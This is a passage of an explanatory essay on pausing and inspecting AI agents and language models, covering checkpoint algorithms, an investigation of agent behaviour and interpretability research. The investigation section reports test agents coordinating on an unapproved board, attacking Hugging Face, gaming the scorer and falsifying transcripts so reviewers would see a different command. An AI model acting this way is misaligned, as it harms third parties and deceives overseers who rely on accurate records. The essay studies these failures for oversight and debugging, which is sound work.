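Suppose the coder begins by saving its state and sending a marker to the planner. Before the marker arrives, the planner sends its request to edit auth.ts. The planner then receives the marker, saves a state in which it has sent the request, and sends a marker back. The coder receives the request after its own save but before the planner's marker, so it records the request as in transit. After a restart, the system delivers the request once. The duplicate edit can't happen either, because if the planner sends a request after saving, its marker is ahead of the request on the same connection, and the coder has already saved by the time the request arrives. The saved states may never have existed at the same moment, but the system could have passed through that combination.

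Data-processing systems such as Apache Flink use a variant of this algorithm. LangGraph and AGDebugger use simpler methods. AGDebugger keeps all undelivered messages in one queue, so it can keep track of them. LangGraph waits until every node in a super-step has finished, and LangChain notes that nodes running in parallel share a single checkpoint boundary. No messages are in transit at that point, but the agents have to wait for each other. If one agent needs ten minutes to run its tests and two others finish in five seconds, the next full checkpoint comes after ten minutes. LangGraph also treats a sub-agent built as a graph within a graph as one super-step by default, so the user can't return to a point inside its work unless the developer gives it its own checkpoints.

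The Chandy–Lamport algorithm would let independent agents continue working, but it would be awkward to apply to them. An agent waiting for a long command would have to save its state mid-command or leave the marker unanswered until the command finished. The algorithm also requires a complete list of the connections between agents, but two agents that edit the same folder can communicate through its files, which carry no markers.

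### Reading 70,000 messages afterwards

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. A snapshot tool built around the intended design would have listed no connections between the agents.

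METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. Two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, starting more than two weeks after the attack wound down. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its full written reasoning.

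Agent debuggers display this kind of record, but there was far too much of it for people to step through. At ten seconds for each message or file, one person would need 194 hours to read the board alone. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which sorted messages into categories and searched the transcripts. The investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and describe these agents as "often-unreliable".

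The main board started on July 8, when an agent asked for help with a task that turned out to be impossible. Groups of agents then looked for a general way to fool the program that scored the exercises. This work led to the attack on Hugging Face on July 11. The investigators concluded that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The written reasoning showed that agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task.

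Much of this organization would be hard to see from one agent's run. A single agent coordinated several of the projects, and the agents it assigned work to often passed parts of that work on to others. In a random sample of 30 transcripts, nine contained work that traced back to this agent's assignments. Someone who paused one of those nine runs between actions might have found only a small technical request from another agent, with no sign of how many others were working towards the same goal.

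Some of the records were also false. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to alter them. They found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined contained small falsifications. This undermines the main assumption behind stopping between actions, which is that the state at that point is explicit and correct. A person who approved such a call would probably have approved a different command from the one that ran. Comparing the files before and after each call, as AgentStepper does, could reveal some of these substitutions if the comparison runs where the agent can't interfere with it.

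The investigators' data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and they had to reconstruct timestamps, which may contain small errors. They don't know why so many agents stopped early on July 12. OpenAI had limited the investigation to certain dates and seven questions, so it didn't cover earlier incidents during training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems.

In the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, readers quoted passages from the full report that add two further limits. One concerns the AI analysts, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a minor part in the incident. One analyst described a malicious and deceptive action without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. A second analyst's review of that account suggested that it might have overstated how serious the behavior was. The investigators found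 no specific evidence that either analyst had downplayed the action on purpose.

They also couldn't run the internal model that was mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. So although they could read what an agent wrote just before it joined the attack, they couldn't return the agent to that point, change one message and see whether it would still have joined.

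## The view that no single pause shows the computation

The investigators at OpenAI had the agents' full written reasoning but couldn't explain why so many agents stopped early on July 12. Sceptics think a complete record of a network's activations would leave similar gaps. A network can spread one concept over many units and use many parts at once, so a person could have every activation and still not know how the network got its answer.

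In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue against trying to reverse-engineer networks from their smallest parts. They point out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, but an explanation that a person can hold in their head is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture the model's behavior, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. Any short explanation has to leave out rare cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott note that the risks often lie in those cases.

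This is a good argument against short explanations of whole models, but someone who stops a model at one token usually wants to explain one output. "It had already worked out 491 before the tool ran" is a short explanation, and it doesn't imply that the model could be smaller or will work the same way on the next problem.

*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent may be to run it in the same environment. If so, a saved state would be more useful for running copies of the agent from that point than for anything a person could read in it.

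Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is known for calling today's networks "giant inscrutable matrices". His *AGI Ruin* lists difficulties that he thinks researchers aren't on course to solve soon enough. He doesn't claim that any of them would be unsolvable if researchers had a century and unlimited retries.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested how much complete access helps in studying a machine that engineers already understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. An Atari game console used a nearly identical version. The simulation gives the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. The researchers ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* for ten seconds each and applied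 standard neuroscience methods.

An engineer would explain the chip as a repeating cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then, for example, adds the numbers in two registers (small stores for values in use) and saves the result. None of the methods found this cycle:

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
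| Disabling one transistor at a time | 186 that stopped only one game | They do general jobs such as addition |
| Comparing activity with pixel brightness | A few transistors that tracked it closely | The five examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Correlating pairs of transistors | Very weak links between most pairs | Strong coordination across larger groups |
| Averaging activity by region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products |
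| Predicting one region from another's past | Some real influences between regions | Others were missing, and one was false |
| Compressing all activity into six signals | Matches with the clock and the read-write signal | How the chip processes information |

The disabling test is the closest to what interpretability researchers do with hooks. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on and checked whether each of three games still drew its first frame. In 1,560 cases none of the games drew it, and in 1,565 cases all three did. A transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong might be part of an adder that the other two games didn't need while starting up, so calling it a "Donkey Kong transistor" could be misleading.

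The comparison with neural networks has limits. The simulator was too slow to play the games for long, so the recordings cover little more than startup. The researchers couldn't choose which instructions the chip executed, and they say the disabling test would have been far more informative if they could have. People who study language models can choose the input and repeat it with one word changed. On the other hand, engineers designed the chip in named modules, so the researchers could compare their results with a correct explanation, which nobody has for a trained network. Jonas and Kording blame the methods and don't claim that the chip is beyond understanding, but their result shows that complete access to a system isn't enough to understand it.

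### More concepts than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain one reason why individual numbers in a network are hard to interpret. Suppose a network has to store three equally important concepts in two numbers, and each concept is rarely active. The best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the concepts' directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1, 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right).$$

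The activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of all active concepts. To read concept $i$, the network computes the dot product $d_i \cdot h$. If only concept 1 is active, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −0.5. If concepts 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are each 0.5 and the reading for concept 3 is −1. If all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0, the same as if nothing were active.

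A network can remove much of this interference by replacing negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. When one concept is active, the readings are then 1, 0, 0, which is correct. When two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right concepts at half strength. If each concept is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about three cases out of 10,000, so adding the third concept causes little error.

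A person who looks at the stored numbers one at a time can tell less about which concepts are active. The first number is −0.5 for both concept 2 and concept 3. It is 0.5 when concept 1 is active with one of the others, and also when concept 1 is active alone at half strength. Researchers call a unit like this polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so adding dimensions makes room for many more concepts. A programmer could also rotate the whole residual stream vector and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave identically with different numbers in the stream. So there is no reason to expect any one of those 4,096 numbers to mean anything alone, even without superposition.

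Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbors in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active, its two neighbors each read about 0.31. A monitor that compares activations with a stored direction for deception could therefore raise a false alarm over an unrelated concept. For this reason, the researchers warn against relying on such comparisons.

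Networks can also calculate in superposition. In one experiment, a network with 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 numbers. The obvious method uses two neurons per number, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 numbers. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, the network represented more numbers than it had neurons, and every neuron became highly polysemantic.

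These were tiny networks with artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which results carry over to real models. There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2021 study of BERT, an older model. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and found a convincing pattern. With a different set of texts, the same neuron responded most to other kinds of sentences.

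### When later parts compensate

Removing part of a network to find out what it did works badly if another part can take over. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues switched off an attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect, but it is more often called self-repair.

Suppose attention head A adds 4 points to the score of the right token, and head B, a few layers later, adds 1. A researcher deletes A's output. The residual stream that B reads now lacks A's contribution, so B adds 4 points instead of 1. The score falls only from 5 to 4, so A seems to have contributed only one point, although it supplied four of the original five.

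Rescaling can hide part of the damage even without a backup head. Before the model computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so removing one contribution makes the others larger. Suppose two heads each add 3 in the direction of the answer, and everything else adds up to 8 at right angles to it. The vector has length 10, and after rescaling to length 1, its component towards the answer is 0.6. Removing one head reduces that component to 3/√73, or about 0.35, rather than halving it to 0.3.

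An edit that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model wasn't using the value. A researcher who suspects that B is the backup can save B's output from a normal run, then delete A in a second run and use a hook to replace B's output with the saved one. The score then drops by the full four points. This requires knowing which part is the backup. Freezing every part after A removes that requirement, but it also blocks A's normal effects through those parts, so it measures only A's direct contribution.

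Hendrycks and Hiscott mention that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which is a cruder sign of redundancy. They take this as evidence that the organization of the parts matters more than any single part. Similarly, ideas deleted from a model's written reasoning often reappear.

### How much a dictionary recovers

In the triangle, anyone who knows the three directions and that usually only one concept is active can work out which one. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find such directions in real models. Elhage and colleagues expected this to be difficult, partly because nobody knows how many directions to look for.

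In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. No comparable list of true features exists for a real language model, so Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead tried a practical task, detecting harmful requests to a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. Some of the requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training examples.

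A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in an activation, was nearly perfect even on these prompts. A probe using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features could fit them but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

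In March 2025, the team announced that it would give lower priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues write that current autoencoders are far from finding a model's true concepts, and that it is "unclear to us if such 'true concepts' even exist". One possible explanation of their result is that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and that the linear probe combines many related ones.

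The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a better probe. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the team replied that the experiment was only one factor, alongside failures on other tasks and known faults in the autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* supports the team on the practical point. It found that autoencoders sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to simpler methods brought no consistent improvement.

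Smith and colleagues did find one good use for their autoencoders. The features helped them quickly spot irrelevant differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets, which a probe could have learned to detect. Simpler methods might have found these differences too. An autoencoder's features can suggest what to investigate at a pause, but finding no matching feature doesn't show that a concept is absent.

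### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read from the start. In Llama-3.1-8B, every feed-forward neuron connects to all 4,096 numbers in the residual stream. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which training forces most weights to zero, so each neuron has few connections. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still perform a given simple task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about as well. Disabling a circuit severely damaged performance on its task even with the rest of the network intact, as we would expect if other parts can't easily take over.

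The residual stream also became sparser, which leaves fewer active numbers to interpret at a pause. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. Those that training had set to zero need no explanation, and a substantial fraction of the rest could each be explained separately. This wasn't true of the ordinary models used for comparison, including Pythia-70m, a small model with 70 million weights.

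Sparse models are unlikely to replace ordinary ones soon. Elhage and colleagues expected that removing superposition would greatly reduce performance, because superposition lets a network act like a much larger one. They saw more hope in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some blocks of neurons for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computation.

The OpenAI researchers also tried to connect the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps called bridges that convert activations between them. The training required a mix of layers from the two models to still predict text well. In principle, a person could pause the ordinary model and examine the converted activation in the sparse one. But two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so the person would still need to check any explanation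 of the sparse model in the ordinary one.

### When one fact is enough

Researchers can answer many questions about a paused model without understanding its whole mechanism. An operator may only want to know whether the model has recognized a request as harmful, and the linear probe detected this well without explaining how the model does it. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which researchers can measure progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to tests of a Claude Sonnet model's awareness that it was being evaluated, in which simple edits to activations worked better than complex methods.

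Nanda once hoped for much more from interpretability. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". In the interview, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring, and they work. Marks has long doubted that exhaustive, highly accurate explanations would be much more valuable than approximate ones. He argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a vague version should be useful already.

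Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote in 2025 that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". That claim is harder to defend since Anthropic's auditors used natural language autoencoders to trace Claude's unexpected Russian replies to faulty training data. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and changes them to alter the model's behavior. This method also requires access to activations, so their objection to explaining a network neuron by neuron doesn't rule out pausing it to read its activations.

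Researchers can only probe for a property they have already thought of, and they usually need labelled examples to train the probe. The auditors would have had little reason to train one for the Russian case in advance.

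## Whether a model's internal steps come in an order that can be followed

A probe can show that a model has recognized a harmful request, but it measures only one property at one moment, which isn't enough to follow a computation step by step. A network's layers always run in the same order, but researchers disagree about whether the steps of a problem follow that order, with one layer containing the first intermediate result and a later layer containing the next.

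The question about the animal that spins webs can be used to test whether the steps come in order. If the model first identifies the spider and then looks up how many legs it has, "spider" should appear at an earlier layer than "eight". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model should change the answer to six, but only if the swap comes before the model has looked up the legs. People who doubt that there are steps think the model may have memorized the answer to the whole question, or may work out several partial results at once in different places. Experiments have found clear examples of both.

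### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They drew attribution graphs, which show how concepts inside a model influence each other and the output on one prompt. Most neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so they make poor nodes for such a graph. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model, described in their companion paper *Circuit Tracing*. It keeps the original's attention layers but imitates the feed-forward layers with 30 million features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder.

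The imitation is imperfect, so on each prompt they add the missing difference back in as "error nodes". These keep the numbers correct, but nobody can interpret them. The researchers also copy the attention weights from the original model's run and hold them fixed. One feature can then influence another only through additions and multiplications by constants, so each feature's input splits into separate contributions:

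$$u_t = \sum_s a_s w_{st} + e_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the input to feature $t$, $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$, $w_{st}$ is the combined weight of the direct paths between them, and $e_t$ covers the error nodes and constants. Each product $a_s w_{st}$ becomes an edge in the graph. The researchers prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then manually group features with related meanings.

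The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the original model and test it by suppressing or activating features there. They say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from these successes. The graph also misses some steps because it treats the attention weights as fixed. When the model gave the opposite of "small", the concept of an antonym seemed to work partly by changing which tokens the attention heads attended to, which the graph can't show.

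### A capital, a sum and a rhyme

The simplest case is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by running the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

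This is what we would expect if the model works in two steps. But the graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas. The model uses both routes on the same prompt, so a person who stopped it at the Texas step would see only part of how it reached the answer.

Addition is less sequential. To compute 36 + 59, the model follows two routes in parallel. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer. The steps within each route come in order, but neither route has to finish before the other starts. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its response described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which doesn't match the graph.

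The model reused the last-digit step in another task. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That year is 1995, the sum of 36 and 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

The third case involves an order across tokens. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the rhyming couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended the line with the chosen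 word in 70% of cases.

These features were active only at the line break, and editing them anywhere else had no effect. Someone who paused the model halfway through the second line would not find them active, although the plan was still influencing the line. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The replacement model may lack the right features for the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

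Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rhyme test on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. They edited the autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and converted the edit into a change to the activation. When that change was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, but the steering worked only about half the time. Some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

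The researchers suggest that the plan may have most of its effect at a different layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the autoencoder may reconstruct it imperfectly. Imperfect reconstruction would be a fault in the tool, but if the plan is spread over several tokens, no single stopping point contains all of it.

### Swapping a step in larger models

The experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* test the same idea on newer Claude models and on many more prompts. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers measure how much of each word's Jacobian lens direction an activation $h$ contains, exchange the two amounts and leave the rest alone:

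$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

The columns of the matrix $V$ are the two directions. Its pseudoinverse $V^{+}$ extracts the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. After this swap, the model gave the number of legs as 6 instead of 8.

On 50 two-step factual questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate concept moved the matching new answer to first place in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17 percent earlier than direct swaps of the answers, so the model had apparently used the concept before it computed the answer. If swapping "spider" for another animal worked only because the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", so that the numbers were partly swapped too, both kinds of swap should have taken effect at the same depth.

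Gurnee and colleagues also located the intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways. They split the result into a part inside the J-space, which the lens can describe, and a much larger remainder. Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of trials on 90 questions, and swapping only the remainder changed it in 28%. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space content at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. So the remainder seems to affect the answer mainly by bringing the concept back into the J-space at later layers.

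A longer calculation shows most clearly where the steps are ordered and where they overlap. Opus 4.5 had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, are all absent from the lens for roughly the first third of the network. All three then rise in the rankings together. They separate only at about 71% of the model's depth, where 21 reaches first place. It is followed by 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 reaches first place only in the final layers. The researchers report that activation patching, which replaces activations at chosen layers with ones from another run, identified the same depths as important for the calculation.

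A person stepping through these layers would see the steps in the right order, but overlapping. By the time 21 ranks first, the model has already begun to represent 42 and 49.

Some swaps failed for reasons mostly unrelated to order. The researchers replaced one argument with another, such as France with China, in prompts that asked for different facts about the argument. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, the correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that don't match the lens's number words.

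### What a model can do without the J-space

If reasoning steps pass through the J-space, suppressing it should damage reasoning and spare most other abilities. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions at every token, over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal wouldn't simply block its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero.

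The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks. Even the heaviest suppression had almost no effect on how well it answered multiple-choice exams, judged whether a review was positive, found the odd one out or picked an answer out of a passage. Its performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia questions, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 without suppression. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. They think this is because the model doesn't have to keep the steps in the J-space if it writes them down.

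The same fact can be essential for one task and irrelevant to another. The team gave the model Spanish passages and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish. The model could also break lines of text at about the right width although no character count appeared in the lens. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the count appeared, and changing it changed the answer.

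Stepping through a model with the lens can reveal the steps of unfamiliar reasoning but miss routine ones. The lens may also miss steps because it is built by averaging over many prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds in toy models that this averaging favors directions that behave the same way across contexts, so the lens will tend to miss an intermediate result that a model encodes differently in each context.

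### Steps that come too late, and answers that come too early

Older models also show signs of working in order. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) presents strong evidence that models answer the first part of a two-step question in the lower layers and the second part only afterwards, in the middle and upper layers. This order can cause errors, because a fact needed for the second step may be stored in a layer that the computation has already passed. If a model identifies the spider at layer 20 but only lower layers could supply its leg count, the model will fail despite knowing both facts.

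The researchers tested this explanation with back-patching, which copies an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue, giving it another chance at the second step. Some of these edits led to the correct answer, though most users would do better to let the model write out its reasoning. A related method in *Patchscopes* (2024) moves an activation to another place and lets the model continue, so that the output reveals what the activation contained. In a test on Vicuna 13B with 46 two-step questions, moving the result of the first step worked best when it was placed in layers 6 to 16. By later layers, the model had probably already processed the second part of the question.

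In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), researchers trained models on longer chains of facts. They trained a probe to find each intermediate entity, and also replaced activations with ones from a run where only one of those entities differed. Both methods indicated that the models looked up the entities layer by layer.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, doubt that this applies to models that haven't been trained specifically for such chains. They used questions with up to four steps and two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly along with every single step. They then looked for the earliest layer at which the patching method could reveal each entity. The averages for Llama 3 on four-step questions were:

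| Entity | At the subject of the question | At the last token of the question |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Second intermediate | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Third intermediate | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Final answer | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The numbers in the last column fall from top to bottom, whereas they would rise if the model worked through the chain in order. The final answer becomes readable at the end of the question before the first intermediate entity becomes readable even at the subject.

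Liu and colleagues explain this as a loose kind of recall. Early feed-forward layers bring up facts associated with the words at many token positions, and later attention layers select the ones that fit. For the question "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Hamlet* was born?", the words "capital" and "Hamlet" may be enough to suggest London before the model has identified Shakespeare or England. The early guess can then help the model choose its answer.

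A model may not use the information that can be read from an early layer, so the team also ran a causal test. They replaced single activations with ones from a run with noise added to the subject, and measured how much less likely the right answer became. The early recall influenced the answer, more so in the weaker model and on questions with more steps. The patching method produces noisy text from early layers, but the answer still appeared first on four-step questions in Llama 3 after the researchers filtered out likely coincidences.

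Liu and colleagues found no such reversal on two-step questions, which supply most of the evidence for an order. The arithmetic in Opus 4.5 took more steps, and they still came in order. Loose association helps less there, since few texts would link 4, 17, 2 and 7 to 49. The type of problem may therefore matter as much as the number of steps. Liu and colleagues also studied much smaller models than Opus, so a stronger model might rely less on early guesses.

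### Models that repeat their layers

In a looped model, some layers run several times for each token, using the same weights each time. Wang and Reid (2026) studied two looped models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, which makes 192 layer steps. Huginn-0125 runs two layers once, repeats a block of four layers, and then runs two final layers once. With 16 repetitions of the block, that makes 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 layer steps.

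Each repetition looks like a natural step, but the usual tools need some adjustment. A hook attached to a layer runs every time the layer does, and an ordinary recorder keeps only the last activation and gives no warning. Wang and Reid therefore treated each repetition of a layer as a separate layer. Earlier, in 2025, other researchers decoded Huginn's states with the logit lens and a similar method that uses the model's own final layers. They found that the two methods disagreed systematically, and they found little evidence of a readable chain of reasoning.

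Their own first attempt on Ouro also seemed to show very little, because a lens aimed at the model's final state produced only punctuation in the first three loops. A separate lens for each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. The first lens had failed because its single matrix couldn't follow information from one loop to the next.

The researchers traced the problem with a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Ouro represented Italy in both the second and third loops, but when they used the lens to carry the second loop's activation forward into the third, they could no longer recover Italy. Ouro is trained to predict the next token at the end of every loop, so each loop converts its results into a form close to output tokens, and the next loop converts them back into a form it can use.

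So the ends of Ouro's loops are good places to read the model. One layer before the last loop ends, the most likely token in a direct reading matches the model's final output 71% of the time. But editing Ouro between loops is harder, because the next loop tends to rebuild the original content from the rest of the computation. This is like changing a variable in a debugger and finding that the program has restored the old value a few lines later. An edit works only if the researcher repeats it in every remaining loop.

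Huginn has no such training at the end of each repetition, and it carries content forward through all 16 by continually recomputing it from the input, which it receives again each time. Edits take effect only within about two repetitions of the state that the lens is aimed at, so a researcher has to make them near the right point. When Wang and Reid swapped a concept that Huginn had computed itself, the model named the replacement in 98% of cases. When they inserted a new concept from outside, the model never named it in 97 attempts, so a researcher who can redirect a step that a model is already taking may not be able to add one.

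### Reasoning in vectors and revising whole drafts

Other designs remove the written steps. In Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, the model can reason by using the final residual stream at the current position as the input to the next pass, instead of choosing a token. This second route from the top of the network to the bottom lets the model continue a long calculation without putting its intermediate results into words. A person can still pause the model after each vector, and the vectors come in a fixed order.

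But one vector doesn't have to correspond to one step. In an example from the Coconut researchers, the model had to work out 3 × 3 × 60. When they decoded the first vector into tokens, the likely ones included 9 (3 × 3) and 180 (3 × 60). In written reasoning, the model would normally choose one of these routes before continuing, whereas the vector encoded both. Reporting only the top token would make it look as if the model had already settled on one.

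Diffusion language models don't write from left to right. A typical one starts with a reply whose positions are all blank. On each forward pass, it predicts all the missing tokens together, keeps those it is most confident about and predicts the rest again on the next pass. Some versions can also replace tokens filled in earlier. Anyone can read the draft after each pass, but the order in which the positions are filled may not follow the argument in the text.

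In 2025, researchers found that the correct answer was often available in open diffusion models about halfway through the passes, while the model was still working on the rest of the reply. Someone who paused the model then could find the answer in place before the sentences that are supposed to lead to it were written. To test whether the answer depends on one of those sentences, they would have to change the sentence in the draft, blank out the answer and let the model fill it in again.

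## Whether a reading taken mid-task is true

Most of the evidence about the order of a model's steps came from readings, such as a lens that ranked 21 first and later ranked 42 first, and readings can be wrong. Suppose a user pauses the repair job on auth.ts before the edit, and an activation-reading tool reports that the model is about to delete the failing tests instead of fixing the code. The user can check this report in three ways.

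Suppose a tool reports mid-task that a model plans to delete the tests. The user can check this report in three ways. The first is to compare the tool's output with known facts. If the tool also reports that five tests failed when the log lists three, its other claims deserve less trust. The second is to weaken the activation pattern behind the report and resume the run. If the report is true, the model should become less likely to delete the tests. The third is to let the run continue unchanged and see whether the model deletes them.

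A reading can pass one of these tests and fail another. A tool that measured only how hard a problem is would predict wrong answers fairly well, even if the model didn't represent its answers as wrong. An edit can change behavior just by damaging the model, so researchers compare it with a random edit of the same size. Researchers can compare readings with known facts only for claims that someone can check.

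### False statements about the text

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation in a few sentences, often make claims that don't match known facts. For example, one description of an activation from the carrot couplet mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied such errors by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out every checkable claim about the text, judged whether it was true and noted how specific it was. Haiku was generally reliable but misjudged some claims.

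Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source that the passage didn't mention. Like this one, most false claims were related to the text's subject. This may be because the verbalizer, the half of the NLA that writes the descriptions, is a complete language model. Once it has identified a subject, it can add plausible details that aren't in the activation.

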